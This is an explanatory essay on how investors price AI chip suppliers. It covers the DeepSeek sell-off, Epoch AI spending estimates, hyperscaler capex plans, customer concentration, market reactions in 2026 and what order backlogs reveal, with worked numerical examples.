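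The amount of computing used is the number of tasks multiplied by the computing each task needs. In the worked example, suppose the number of tasks grows 50% in the second year but better software cuts the computing per task by a fifth. Computing used then grows only 20%, and orders are 60 instead of 105. The supplier sees the same drop in orders as if growth in the number of tasks had slowed from 50% to 20%.

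Technology executives replied that cheaper AI would raise total use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power would lead factories to install more engines (Northeastern University). Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, argued similarly that "the markets are getting it wrong". A second article in Fortune (2025) supported their view, arguing that companies could afford to build R1 into many processes where earlier reasoning models had cost too much.

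Nadella and Gelsinger had an interest in saying so. The paradox is also less reassuring for suppliers than it sounds, because total computing use could rise as Jevons predicted and chip makers' shares could still deserve to fall. If the computing needed per task halves, the number of tasks has to double just to keep total use level, and suppliers would then receive only replacement orders. In the example, tasks must grow about 2.5-fold to keep orders at 70, and threefold to reach the 105 that investors expected.

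In the event, demand for chips kept rising. Epoch AI has estimated spending on AI chips by quarter, in constant 2025 dollars:

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips |
| --- | --- |
| October–December 2024 | $39 billion |
| January–March 2025 | $42 billion |
| April–June 2025 | $43 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $51 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $60 billion |

Spending rose in every quarter and was 56% higher at the end of the year than just before the sell-off. Investors who sold Nvidia shares because they expected chip sales to shrink in 2025 were wrong. It is less clear that the executives were right about the reason, because models also became more capable that year and companies had probably placed some of the 2025 orders before they had heard of R1. Nobody can observe how many chips companies would have bought if AI had stayed expensive.

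The share-price losses along the supply chain don't fit the accelerator principle neatly either. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC's US-listed shares fell more than 15% and those of its supplier ASML nearly 8%. If investors had simply applied the principle, ASML would have fallen further than TSMC. ASML also sells machines for making chips unrelated to AI, which may explain part of the difference.

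### The Barclays downgrade of October 2026

On October 14, 2026, analysts at the bank Barclays lowered their ratings of Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the data-storage company NetApp. *Dell Falls 8% as Barclays Cuts Rating and Target to $574* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Dell's shares were down 8% by late morning, and they ended the day down 11%. HPE lost 8% and NetApp 7%, according to *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026). Dell's share price had more than quadrupled over the previous year.

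The Barclays analysts disagreed with investors' belief that ordinary companies, as opposed to cloud providers, were starting to replace their servers to run AI. They estimated that businesses were spending just 5% of their IT budgets on AI, and said server makers' sales to businesses were strong more because of the cost of memory than because of AI.

Higher memory prices can raise a server maker's revenue even if it sells no more servers. Suppose a server costs $100, including $30 for memory, and the price of memory doubles. If the maker passes the increase on, the server costs $130, and revenue grows 30% on the same number of servers. An investor who mistakes this for AI adoption will forecast more growth. If memory later returns to its old price, revenue falls 23% with no change in AI use.

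The downgrade also concerns the retirement rate, which rises for a while when a wave of early replacement, known in the industry as a hardware refresh, takes place. In the worked example with growth of 20%, retiring 30% of equipment instead of 20% raises second-year orders by 25%, from 60 to 75. Investors who expected a refresh were counting on extra sales of this kind, and Barclays told them that the refresh had not begun. That does not rule out a later one, and Kobie reports that the analysts' stated concern was timing.

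Barclays' argument does not explain all of that week's losses. Kobie reports that Oracle fell 9%, more than HPE or NetApp, and CoreWeave fell 15%, more than any of the three companies Barclays had downgraded. Oracle and CoreWeave are mainly buyers of servers, so expensive memory raises their costs, but weak demand from ordinary companies for their own servers should matter less to them than to Dell.

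A warning from the research firm Gartner on the same day fits their losses better. Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. It warned that more than $3.5 trillion of the spending could be exposed to impairment, meaning that owners would have to write down equipment worth less than its recorded value. Hart (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030*, adds that Gartner expected only $3.6 trillion of revenue, leaving a gap of $4.9 trillion, and predicted that more than 80% of independent neoclouds would close by 2030.

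Gartner's warning is about money paid. Less than a month earlier, the firm had described demand for AI infrastructure as strong and hardly affected by memory prices (Kitson, 2026, *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*). Both statements can be true, since companies can be eager to buy equipment that will not pay for itself. But the gap probably overstates the problem, because data centres that open in 2029 or 2030 will earn most of their revenue after the period ends.

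*More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Gartner expected nearly $1 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Spending would reach that total if it grew by about 17% a year. Spending on AI chips alone grew by more than 60% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppliers would therefore see much slower growth even if spending reached the total that Gartner considered too high for the available revenue.

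### How close orders were to falling in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That compares with roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI.

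As a rough calculation from these figures, if capacity rose from 1 to 2.6 over the year, customers bought 1.6. Buying another 1.6 the next year would increase capacity by only 62%. This ignores retired chips, which Epoch AI thinks have had little effect on the total so far because most of the chips are new.

But suppliers' revenue depends on how much customers spend, and each dollar buys more computing every year. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. For spending on chips to stay level, capacity therefore has to grow by about 92%, or between 84% and 102% across that interval.

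| Growth in capacity next year | Change in computing power bought | Change in spending on chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160% (as before) | +160% | +74% |
| 120% | +95% | +31% |
| 92% | +50% | about 0 |
| 62% | about 0 | −32% |

On these numbers, chip orders were not close to falling in 2026. Growth in capacity would have had to slow from 160% to about 92% within a year, and the largest buyers showed no sign of that. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The second row is more worrying for shareholders. If growth in capacity slows to 120%, which would still be very fast for any other kind of equipment, spending on chips grows 31% instead of 74%, leaving it a quarter lower than investors would have forecast from the previous year.

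The calculation relies on Epoch AI's estimates, which for most chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The estimates also count delivered chips whether or not they are running in a data centre yet, so a build-up of idle equipment would not show up in them.

Falling AI prices suggest how much usage must grow to keep data-centre equipment busy. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

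*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the annual decline in cost, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold depending on the test and the level of performance. These estimates track the cost of a fixed level of performance, not the average price customers pay, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out. Some of the decline comes from competition, since developers can charge a premium for a new ability only until their rivals catch up.

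Suppose, though, that the whole thirteenfold decline came from cheaper chips and from models that need less computing. Cheaper chips would account for a factor of about 1.5, so the computing needed for a given task would have fallen almost ninefold. With capacity up 2.6-fold, people would have to do about 23 times as many tasks of the same difficulty each year to use all the chips. Demand for old tasks is unlikely to grow that fast for long. Harder work has probably filled the data centres, including agents that run for hours and the training of new models. Demand for chips therefore depends on developers continuing to find new uses for computing, and a pause of even a year would leave a lot of equipment idle.

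Newer chips increase the amount of agent use needed to fill data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agent use had only tripled that year, about a third of the capacity to run agents would have been idle unless it was used for something else.

### Whether shortages make the effect irrelevant

Many investors would argue that slower growth in AI usage doesn't matter while chips are scarce. Demand "continues to outstrip supply", according to an overview from November 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In a shortage, sales depend on how much suppliers can make, so slower growth in usage reduces the backlog of orders before it affects revenue. The third quarter of 2026 fits this view. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the AI processors it makes with Google than in the previous quarter, and they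 contained twice as much computing power.

The worked example partly supports the argument. With unmet demand of 20, orders were 84 in the second year. If suppliers deliver all of them and usage keeps growing 20% a year, orders are 82 in the third year and 98 in the fourth, so the slowdown barely affects sales. Enough unmet demand can fully offset the effect of slower usage growth on sales.

Nobody outside the industry knows how long the queue for chips is, partly because customers may order the same chips from several suppliers. A shortage encourages suppliers to build factories, which may open after growth in usage has slowed. It also raises prices, as it has for memory, so revenue can fall when the shortage ends even if customers keep buying as many chips.

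The shortage is a good reason to expect strong sales in 2027, but it gives less assurance that share prices will be stable. Most of a fast-growing company's value comes from later years, and news of slower growth in usage leads investors to expect the backlog of orders to run out sooner.

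## How investors price the spending of a few large customers

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026, mostly on AI data centres. Equipment suppliers therefore depend on these four companies' decisions, and on whether the companies' shareholders think the money is well spent. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds data centres mainly for its own products, unlike the other three.

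### Spending plans for 2026

In June the four companies planned to spend up to $720 billion, according to AP's *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked how the plans changed during the year (all figures in billions of dollars):

| Company | January plan | July plan | October plan | Spent July–September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
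| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | at least 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 | about 210 |

Microsoft cut its plan because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity to it. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

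Totals from different sources rarely match because analysts define capex differently. In July the data company FactSet estimated nearly $800 billion for 2026, including customer prepayments and finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases), according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). Not all the money goes to makers of chips and servers. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical budget in the third quarter on servers and networking gear and the rest on data centres. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capex.

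The four companies' third-quarter spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet have said they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Spending would then grow by about 37%, less than half the recent rate. Investors have probably priced in such forecasts, so suppliers' shares could fall if the total were only $900 billion.

### Few customers, and customers that move together

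Company filings and statements from 2024 and 2025 show how much some suppliers relied on their largest customers:

| Supplier | Period | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Quarter to July 2025 | 39% from two direct customers |
| Broadcom | 2024 financial year | About 40% from five end customers |
| Arista Networks (networking gear) | 2024 | 20% from Microsoft, about 15% from Meta |
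| CoreWeave | 2024 | 62% from Microsoft |

Nvidia's direct customers are the companies it bills, including server makers, so the two that made up the 39% may not be cloud companies. But Nvidia said that large cloud companies provided about half of its data-centre revenue that quarter.

A supplier with many customers gains some protection from chance. If one customer orders less than usual, another may order more. Suppose each customer's yearly orders vary by 30% (measured as a standard deviation, the typical distance from the average). If n customers are of equal size, the supplier's total varies by

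30% × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n]

where ρ is the correlation between any two customers' orders. It is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always move in step.

| Number of customers | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 21% | 30% |
| 4 | 15% | 24% | 30% |

Weighting the four companies by the midpoints of their October spending plans, instead of equally, raises the 15% only to 15.2%.

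When customers' orders are independent, going from a hundred customers to four makes total orders five times as variable. When the orders have a correlation of 0.5, the same change makes the total only slightly more variable, because a hundred customers who respond to the same news offer little more protection than four do. The risk for AI suppliers may therefore come less from having few customers than from those customers all betting on the same thing.

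The four companies' spending plans seem to move together, at least in part. All four raised their plans by about 10% or more between January and July. From July to October, though, Meta raised its plan, Microsoft lowered its plan and the other two left theirs unchanged. One year of data from four companies is far too little to estimate a correlation.

Having few customers still matters when only one of them changes its spending plans. Amazon accounts for about 30% of the planned spending, so a 30% cut at Amazon would reduce the total by about 9%, while the same cut by one of a hundred equal customers would reduce it by 0.3%. A large customer can also press for lower prices or design its own chips, as Amazon and Alphabet have done.

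Relying on a few large customers also has advantages. Patatoukas (2012), in *Customer-Base Concentration*, measured the concentration of US companies' customers by squaring each major customer's share of sales and adding the squares. A company that sells equally to four customers scores 0.25, and one that sells equally to a hundred scores 0.01. Suppliers with higher scores earned more on their assets. They spent less on selling and administration per dollar of sales and made better use of their assets, perhaps because a company with a few big customers needs fewer salespeople and can plan production around their orders. But efficient suppliers may be better at winning big customers, so the study does not establish that concentration caused the higher profits.

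This finding can be consistent with the arithmetic above, because a supplier with a few big customers can earn higher profits on average and also see those profits swing more. Investors may pay more for its shares in good years because of the higher profits, and sell them faster on bad news because of the larger swings.

Cohen and Frazzini's *Economic Links and Predictable Returns* (2008) is the best-known evidence that news about customers affects their suppliers' shares. US companies must disclose when one customer provides more than a tenth of their sales, and many name the customer. Cohen and Frazzini used these disclosures from 1980 to 2004 to match suppliers with customers, then ranked the suppliers each month by their customers' share returns in the previous month. Buying the suppliers whose customers had performed best and short-selling those whose customers had performed worst would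 have earned more than 1.5% a month, after adjusting for standard measures of risk.

"Economic Links and Predictable Returns" opens with the golf-club maker Callaway, which cut its sales forecast in June 2001 and quickly lost about 30% of its share price. Shares in Coastcast, which made club heads and sold about half of them to Callaway, barely moved at first but fell over the next two months. Few investors were watching Coastcast, whereas thousands study every announcement by Nvidia's customers, so the delay should be much shorter for AI suppliers. The paper also treats a rise in a customer's share price as good news for its supplier, which is doubtful when the customer's shareholders want it to buy less.

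### What the equipment has to earn

Spending adds value for a company's shareholders only if it earns more than the cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require for providing the money. For equipment that costs I, lasts n years and brings in the same cash each year, the amount needed is

yearly cash = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

With a 10% cost of capital, $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years must bring in $26.4 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs to break even, ignoring tax.

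| Life of $100 billion of equipment | Cash needed each year |
| --- | --- |
| 3 years | $40.2 billion |
| 4 years | $31.5 billion |
| 5 years | $26.4 billion |
| 6 years | $23.0 billion |
| 5 years, idle for the first | $34.7 billion in each of the other four |

If a company spends $100 billion on equipment that brings in only $20 billion a year for five years, the equipment is worth $76 billion on the day the company buys it, and shareholders are $24 billion poorer. The company may still report record revenue. Its suppliers receive the $100 billion either way, but a poor return may reduce the company's next order.

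Alphabet expects its servers and networking gear to last six years and its data centres seven to 40. If the four companies split this year's spending as Alphabet does, and the buildings last 20 years, that spending must bring in about $139 billion a year. If everything lasted five years, the figure would be $193 billion. For comparison, Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was $31 billion before costs, or $124 billion a year at that rate (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

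Some of the return comes from advertising rather than from renting out computing. Meta's AI systems help it choose which posts and advertisements to show, which raises advertising revenue, but outsiders cannot easily separate that increase from growth that would have happened anyway. Meta told analysts that its AI product Muse needs a lot of computing, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That would help Meta earn its required return but, as with DeepSeek's cheap model, suppliers would lose orders unless use grew just as quickly.

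### When shareholders punish spending

On October 29, 2025, Meta narrowed its capex forecast for that year from $66–72 billion to $70–72 billion and warned of a much larger increase in 2026. Its revenue had grown 26%, but its shares fell 11% the next day. A tax charge of nearly $16 billion had cut Meta's profit, but it probably explains little of the fall because it was a one-off and involved no cash. Alphabet also raised its capex forecast that evening, and its shares rose about 2.5%. Alphabet has a large cloud business, so its shareholders could see outside customers paying for the new equipment.

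Meta's shareholders did not always object to higher spending. In January 2026 the company announced its plan to spend $115–135 billion, far more than in 2025, but this time it also forecast much higher revenue than analysts had expected. The shares rose about 10% the next day.

*Capital Investments and Stock Returns* (Titman, Wei and Xie, 2004) gives some support for shareholders' caution about heavy spending. It compared US companies' capex, as a share of sales, with its average over the previous three years. Companies that had raised this share most later earned lower stock returns than similar companies, after allowing for size, recent share performance and the ratio of accounting value to market value. The effect was stronger at companies with plenty of cash and little debt, and it disappeared in years when hostile takeovers were common. Their explanation is that managers with money and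 no fear of a takeover tend to build too much, and that investors are slow to notice.

Meta fits that description closely. It was rich in cash when the boom began, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls the votes, so nobody can take it over against his wishes. In October 2026 it announced a new class of non-voting shares that would help fund investment while preserving his control. But the low returns that the study found after companies invested more don't necessarily show that anybody wasted money. Companies also invest more when capital is cheap, and cheap capital means that investors have accepted lower returns.

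By the autumn of 2026 investors were also watching free cash flow, the cash a company generates from its business minus its capex. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow over 12 months had dropped to $62 billion from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on October 29, 2026, the worst day in its history, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled and its capex plan had not changed. Total revenue and profit were below forecasts, and Google Search revenue grew 12% when analysts had expected 15%. Search pays for many of Alphabet's chips, so a weak quarter for advertising also matters to Nvidia's shareholders. Amazon's shares dropped about 7% in late trading after it also missed forecasts. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in late trading on October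 28, and it was the only one of the four to cut its capex plan. But it had also beaten forecasts, and its Azure cloud business had grown 48%, so the lower spending may have had little to do with the rise.

Raising the total from $730 billion to $1 trillion in 2027 would take about $270 billion more. The four companies have $62 billion of free cash flow, so they would need at least $200 billion from higher profits, borrowing or new shares. In the first half of 2026, Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds and Alphabet announced plans to raise $80 billion by selling shares.

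### September 14: customers might spend less

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and a slowdown in model development. OpenAI's Sam Altman and other AI leaders soon backed the call. The Nasdaq fell slightly on Monday, but the shares of equipment sellers and buyers moved in opposite directions. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that by late morning the SOX, an index of semiconductor companies, was down almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were all up.

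Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the large cloud companies would stop building and rely on the capacity they already had. Their revenue could keep rising while their capex fell. Luria compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which sharply increased its cash flow. The cloud companies' suppliers would lose sales without a similar gain in cash flow.

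Brent crude oil cost more than $108 a barrel that morning, the ten-year Treasury yield touched 5% and investors expected an interest-rate rise that week. Any of these could also have hurt chip shares, but none is a good reason for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to gain, so the split is strong evidence that investors were thinking about customers' spending.

Some details fit this explanation less well. Amazon had the largest spending plan and so the most to save, yet it fell about 1.6%. Intel earns much less from AI than Nvidia, but it fell between 5% and 6% while Nvidia fell just over 3%. Not everyone agreed that spending was at risk, either. Dan Ives argued that other developers would use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, and Luria doubted that the pause would happen at all.

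### October 22: a customer planned to spend more

Suppliers' shares can fall even when a large customer plans to spend more. On October 22, 2026, the day after Meta raised the low end of its capex range by $5 billion, the SOX fell 6.7%, and all 30 companies in the index lost value.

| | September 14 (late morning) | October 22 (close) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SOX | almost −6% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | just over −3% | −4.4% |
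| AMD | −5% to −6% | −8.1% |
| Alphabet | almost +2% | −3.1% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% | −2.2% |
| Meta | +1.4% | −7.0% |
| Amazon | −1.6% | −4.6% |

Meta's change was tiny for its suppliers. It raised the midpoint of its spending range by $2.5 billion, or 0.3% of the four companies' combined plans, and left the top unchanged. The timing also suggests that the new range did not set off the selling. Meta's revenue beat forecasts, and its shares first rose as much as 7%, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). The new range was already public by then, and Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) included it the same evening. The shares did not fall until the next day, when they lost 7%.

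Worries about raising money explain the day's fall better. Meta disclosed about $825 billion of future spending commitments, and a market measure of its default risk rose to a record, 财联社's *美股收盘* (2026) reports. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in an interview that a shortage of capital was holding back the neoclouds, a remark that traders at Wells Fargo blamed for a panic. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at Baird, said investors no longer doubted the technology but wondered how everyone could raise money at once, according to 박's *뉴욕증시, AI 수익성 우려에 기술주 급락…반도체지수 6.7% ↓* (2026).

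Higher capex guidance from a customer can therefore lower its suppliers' share prices. It adds to this year's orders, but if investors conclude that the customer will run short of money sooner, they cut their forecasts for later years, which matter more to the share price.

Falls at individual companies only partly support the idea that investors were worried about credit. CoreWeave lost 10.1% and the data-centre operator Hut 8 lost 10.6%, more than twice as much as Nvidia or Broadcom, which fits that explanation. But Coherent and Lumentum, which make optical parts, fell even more, by 12.5% and 11.5%. The chip-equipment maker Lam Research lost 11.8% after bad news of its own. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) attributes the fall to a warning about delayed shipments, while AP's *Worldwide drops for AI stocks send Wall Street toward its worst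 day* (2026) cites a profit forecast slightly below expectations.

Interest rates and general market mood poorly explain the fall in semiconductor shares. More US shares rose than fell that day, and the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 5.13% to 4.96% (EconoTimes, 2026, *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts*). An equal drop in the discount rate would have raised the value of the hypothetical company described earlier by about 3%. Apple, which has taken little part in the race to build AI infrastructure, closed at a record high.

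An explanation that allows suppliers' shares to fall on both less spending and more spending risks explaining everything. Looking at buyers' shares as well makes it easier to test:

| | Suppliers rise | Suppliers fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers rise | AI looks more profitable | Buyers look likely to spend less |
| Buyers fall | Buyers look likely to overspend | AI looks less profitable, or money harder to raise |

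September 14 belongs in the top right of the table and October 22 in the bottom right. The table is a rough guide, since unrelated news can move both groups, but it rules out some explanations. If investors had sold Nvidia on October 22 because they expected Meta to save money, Meta's shares should have risen.

### OpenAI's revenue on October 8 and December 4

The cloud companies' spending depends partly on what model developers can pay them. OpenAI was private in 2026, so investors relied on leaks about its annualised revenue, which usually means revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure, but Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as subscription income plus a projection from recent usage.

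On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the $68 billion investors had been working with. Oracle's shares fell 5.5%, CoreWeave's 8% and Nvidia's 2.9% (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). A source said the higher figure included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's, while the lower one was net. OpenAI also told investors that its annualised revenue had grown 77% in the third quarter.

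The accounting definition gave investors a reason to sell Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent computing to OpenAI, even though no customer had stopped paying. OpenAI cannot pay its computing bills with a partner's share of a sale, so anyone who had thought it had $68 billion a year to spend now knew it had less.

On December 4, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had ended November at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that the weak reception of GPT-6.2 was partly to blame. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. The SOX fell 6.4%, and CoreWeave was down 12% by mid-afternoon.

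If the target was about $62 billion, the shortfall is about $12 billion a year, or 1.7% of the four large companies' planned capex. OpenAI was also not about to run out of money, since it expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and had $130 billion, according to a source who spoke to Fortune. The direct loss of orders would be too small to justify a 6.4% fall in chip shares, so investors must have taken the report as a sign of a wider problem.

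They may have been too quick to do so. Forlini reports that Google's latest model was winning customers and that Anthropic was strong among businesses. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still uses chips, though perhaps from a different supplier. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day, which suggests that investors saw at least part of OpenAI's problem as a gain for its rivals. Two months is also a short time, and Landymore reports that revenue grew 50% in the quarter before.

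AMD fell 8.0% and Broadcom 7.8%, about as much as Nvidia, which suggests that investors were not just reacting to Nvidia's troubles after Huang's testimony before a Senate committee the previous day. The weak jobs report doesn't explain why chip shares fell more than others. Before the market opened, Nvidia, AMD and Micron were down more than 3%, while futures on the Dow, which reflect where traders expect the index to go, were up 0.2% (中财网, 2026, *OpenAI收入增长停滞 AI芯片股遭遇重挫*). Some of the day's fall reversed a recent gain. Ehsan notes that the SOX had risen 3.9% on December 3 and still finished the week 1.9% higher.

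### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some suppliers have a second reason to care about OpenAI and CoreWeave, because they own part of them or have made other financial promises. Three agreements from 2025 show how this works:

- In September, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed data centres full of Nvidia's systems. It was a letter of intent, not a binding contract.
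- Also in September, Nvidia, already a shareholder in CoreWeave, agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, until 2032.
- In October, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each. OpenAI earns the right in stages by installing AMD's chips, and some stages also require AMD's share price to reach set levels.

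Suppose a chip maker invests 10 in a customer, which spends it all on chips that cost 5 to make. The chip maker reports sales of 10 and a profit of 5, and owns shares in the customer that cost it 10. If investors value the chip maker at 30 times its yearly profit and expect the sale to recur, the sale adds 150 to its market value. If they decide that the sale happened only because of the investment, it should add only about 5, so the chip maker's market value should fall by about 145 even though its chips are the same. If the customer gets into trouble, the chip maker loses future sales and its shares in the customer also lose value.

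Bad news about OpenAI can also lower AMD's share price. That reduces the value of the AMD shares OpenAI hopes to receive under their agreement, which leaves OpenAI with less to spend on chips.

Suppliers have sensible reasons to finance their customers. Nvidia knows more about its customers' orders than a bank does, and a stake in a successful customer can be worth more than the chips that customer buys. The financing becomes dangerous when it pays for a large share of a supplier's sales. It makes little difference to demand if other investors and paying users provide nearly all of a customer's money.

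The share price falls on December 4 suggest that investors did not see these ties as the main problem. AMD and Broadcom both had large agreements to supply OpenAI, but they fell only about one and a half percentage points more than the chip index.

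## What order backlogs reveal and hide about timing

When investors doubt future demand, suppliers often point to their backlog. In December 2025 Oracle reported that customers had committed to $523 billion of future purchases, slightly more than analysts expected. *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending* (Ford and King, 2025) reports that its shares fell 11% the next day. A backlog shows how much customers have agreed to buy, but usually only roughly when they will take delivery. Companies also count commitments of very different strength as backlog.

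### Purchase orders, contracts and announcements

A purchase order is a customer's order for a stated quantity at a stated price, usually for delivery within months. Nvidia has long warned in its annual reports that customers may be able to cancel, change or delay such orders at short notice and without penalty.

A take-or-pay contract obliges the customer to pay for an agreed amount of computing even if it uses less. CoreWeave sells most of its capacity this way, and before its 2025 stock-market listing it said that customers typically paid 15–25% of a contract's value in advance. A customer whose own sales weaken is still bound by such a contract, but it can often leave if the supplier is late. Nebius's 2025 contract with Microsoft, for example, lets Microsoft terminate a service that Nebius fails to deliver on time.

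Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are an accounting measure of the total revenue a company has under contract but has not yet earned. A contract counts only if it binds both sides and the customer will probably pay. The total excludes any part of a contract that the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty.

An announcement of intent is much less binding than an order. Two months after Nvidia announced its letter of intent to invest in OpenAI, it warned that the two companies might never reach a final agreement.

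| | Who can cancel or delay | What the company must disclose about timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase order | Often the customer, sometimes free of charge | Usually nothing specific |
| Take-or-pay contract | The customer, if the supplier is late; otherwise only by agreement | Expected timing, as part of RPO |
| RPO | Depends on the contracts in the total | When it expects to earn the revenue, in broad periods or in words |
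| Announcement of intent | Usually either side | No timetable, though it must not mislead investors |

The rules for reporting remaining performance obligations (RPO) let a company split the total into periods as broad as "the next 12 months" and "the two years after that". The company may also leave out contracts with an original length of a year or less, which excludes many hardware orders. The timing it reports is only a forecast, and Oracle lists its RPO percentages in a filing alongside its other expectations and predictions.

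In 2000, US companies with a material order backlog had to disclose the value of the orders they believed were firm and the portion they did not expect to fill within the year. *Does the Stock Market Fully Appreciate the Implications of Leading Indicators* (Rajgopal, Shevlin and Venkatachalam, 2001) quotes two filings for that year. Motorola expected to ship 94% of its $9.62 billion backlog during 2001. Lockheed Martin expected 72% of its $56.4 billion backlog to take more than a year to fill, and some of those orders depended on money that Congress had not yet approved. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped the explicit requirement in 2020, so companies now have more discretion over whether to report a backlog.

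Even an accurate total can mislead, because it depends on deliveries as well as orders:

backlog at end = backlog at start + new orders − deliveries − cancellations

If a late data centre causes a company to deliver $10 billion less than planned, its year-end backlog is $10 billion larger than it would otherwise have been. A backlog can therefore rise because demand is stronger or because work is slower, and it can fall because customers are leaving or because the supplier is catching up.

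### What a delay costs

Suppose a cloud company has a $100 billion contract that it expects to deliver evenly over four years, but construction problems stretch the work to six. The customer pays at the end of each year, and investors use a 10% discount rate.

| | Four years | Six years | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue | $100 billion | $100 billion | none |
| Revenue next year | $25.0 billion | $16.7 billion | −33% |
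| Present value of revenue | $79.2 billion | $72.6 billion | −8% |

The delay reduces the contract's value by only about 8%, but next year's revenue is a third lower than analysts had forecast. Investors who judge the company only by next year's sales will overreact to the delay.

The 8% figure understates the loss if the company has already bought the equipment. Suppose it paid $60 billion at the start. The delay then reduces the contract's surplus over the equipment cost from $19.2 billion to $12.6 billion, a fall of 35%. If the company can postpone its spending in step with deliveries, the surplus falls by only 8%. A supplier that buys chips before the building is ready has much more to lose from a late building than one that waits.

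### Why investors react to more than the delay

A delay may also be a sign of a problem with the contract. The customer may be short of money, for example, or may have ordered more than it needs.

Suppose 10% of contracts are unsound in this sense. Suppose also that 80% of unsound contracts slip, and that 20% of sound ones slip because of ordinary construction problems. Out of 1,000 contracts, 80 of the 100 unsound ones and 180 of the 900 sound ones would slip. So 80 of the 260 late contracts would be unsound, and news of a slip would raise the chance that a contract is unsound from 10% to about 31%.

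If an unsound contract pays nothing, the $100 billion contract is worth about $70 billion before investors know whether it will be delayed. When they learn of a delay, its value falls 28%, to $50 billion. If they had been certain that the contract was sound, the same news would have lowered its value by 7%. Most of the fall comes from doubt about the customer, even though the contract is still more likely than not to be sound.

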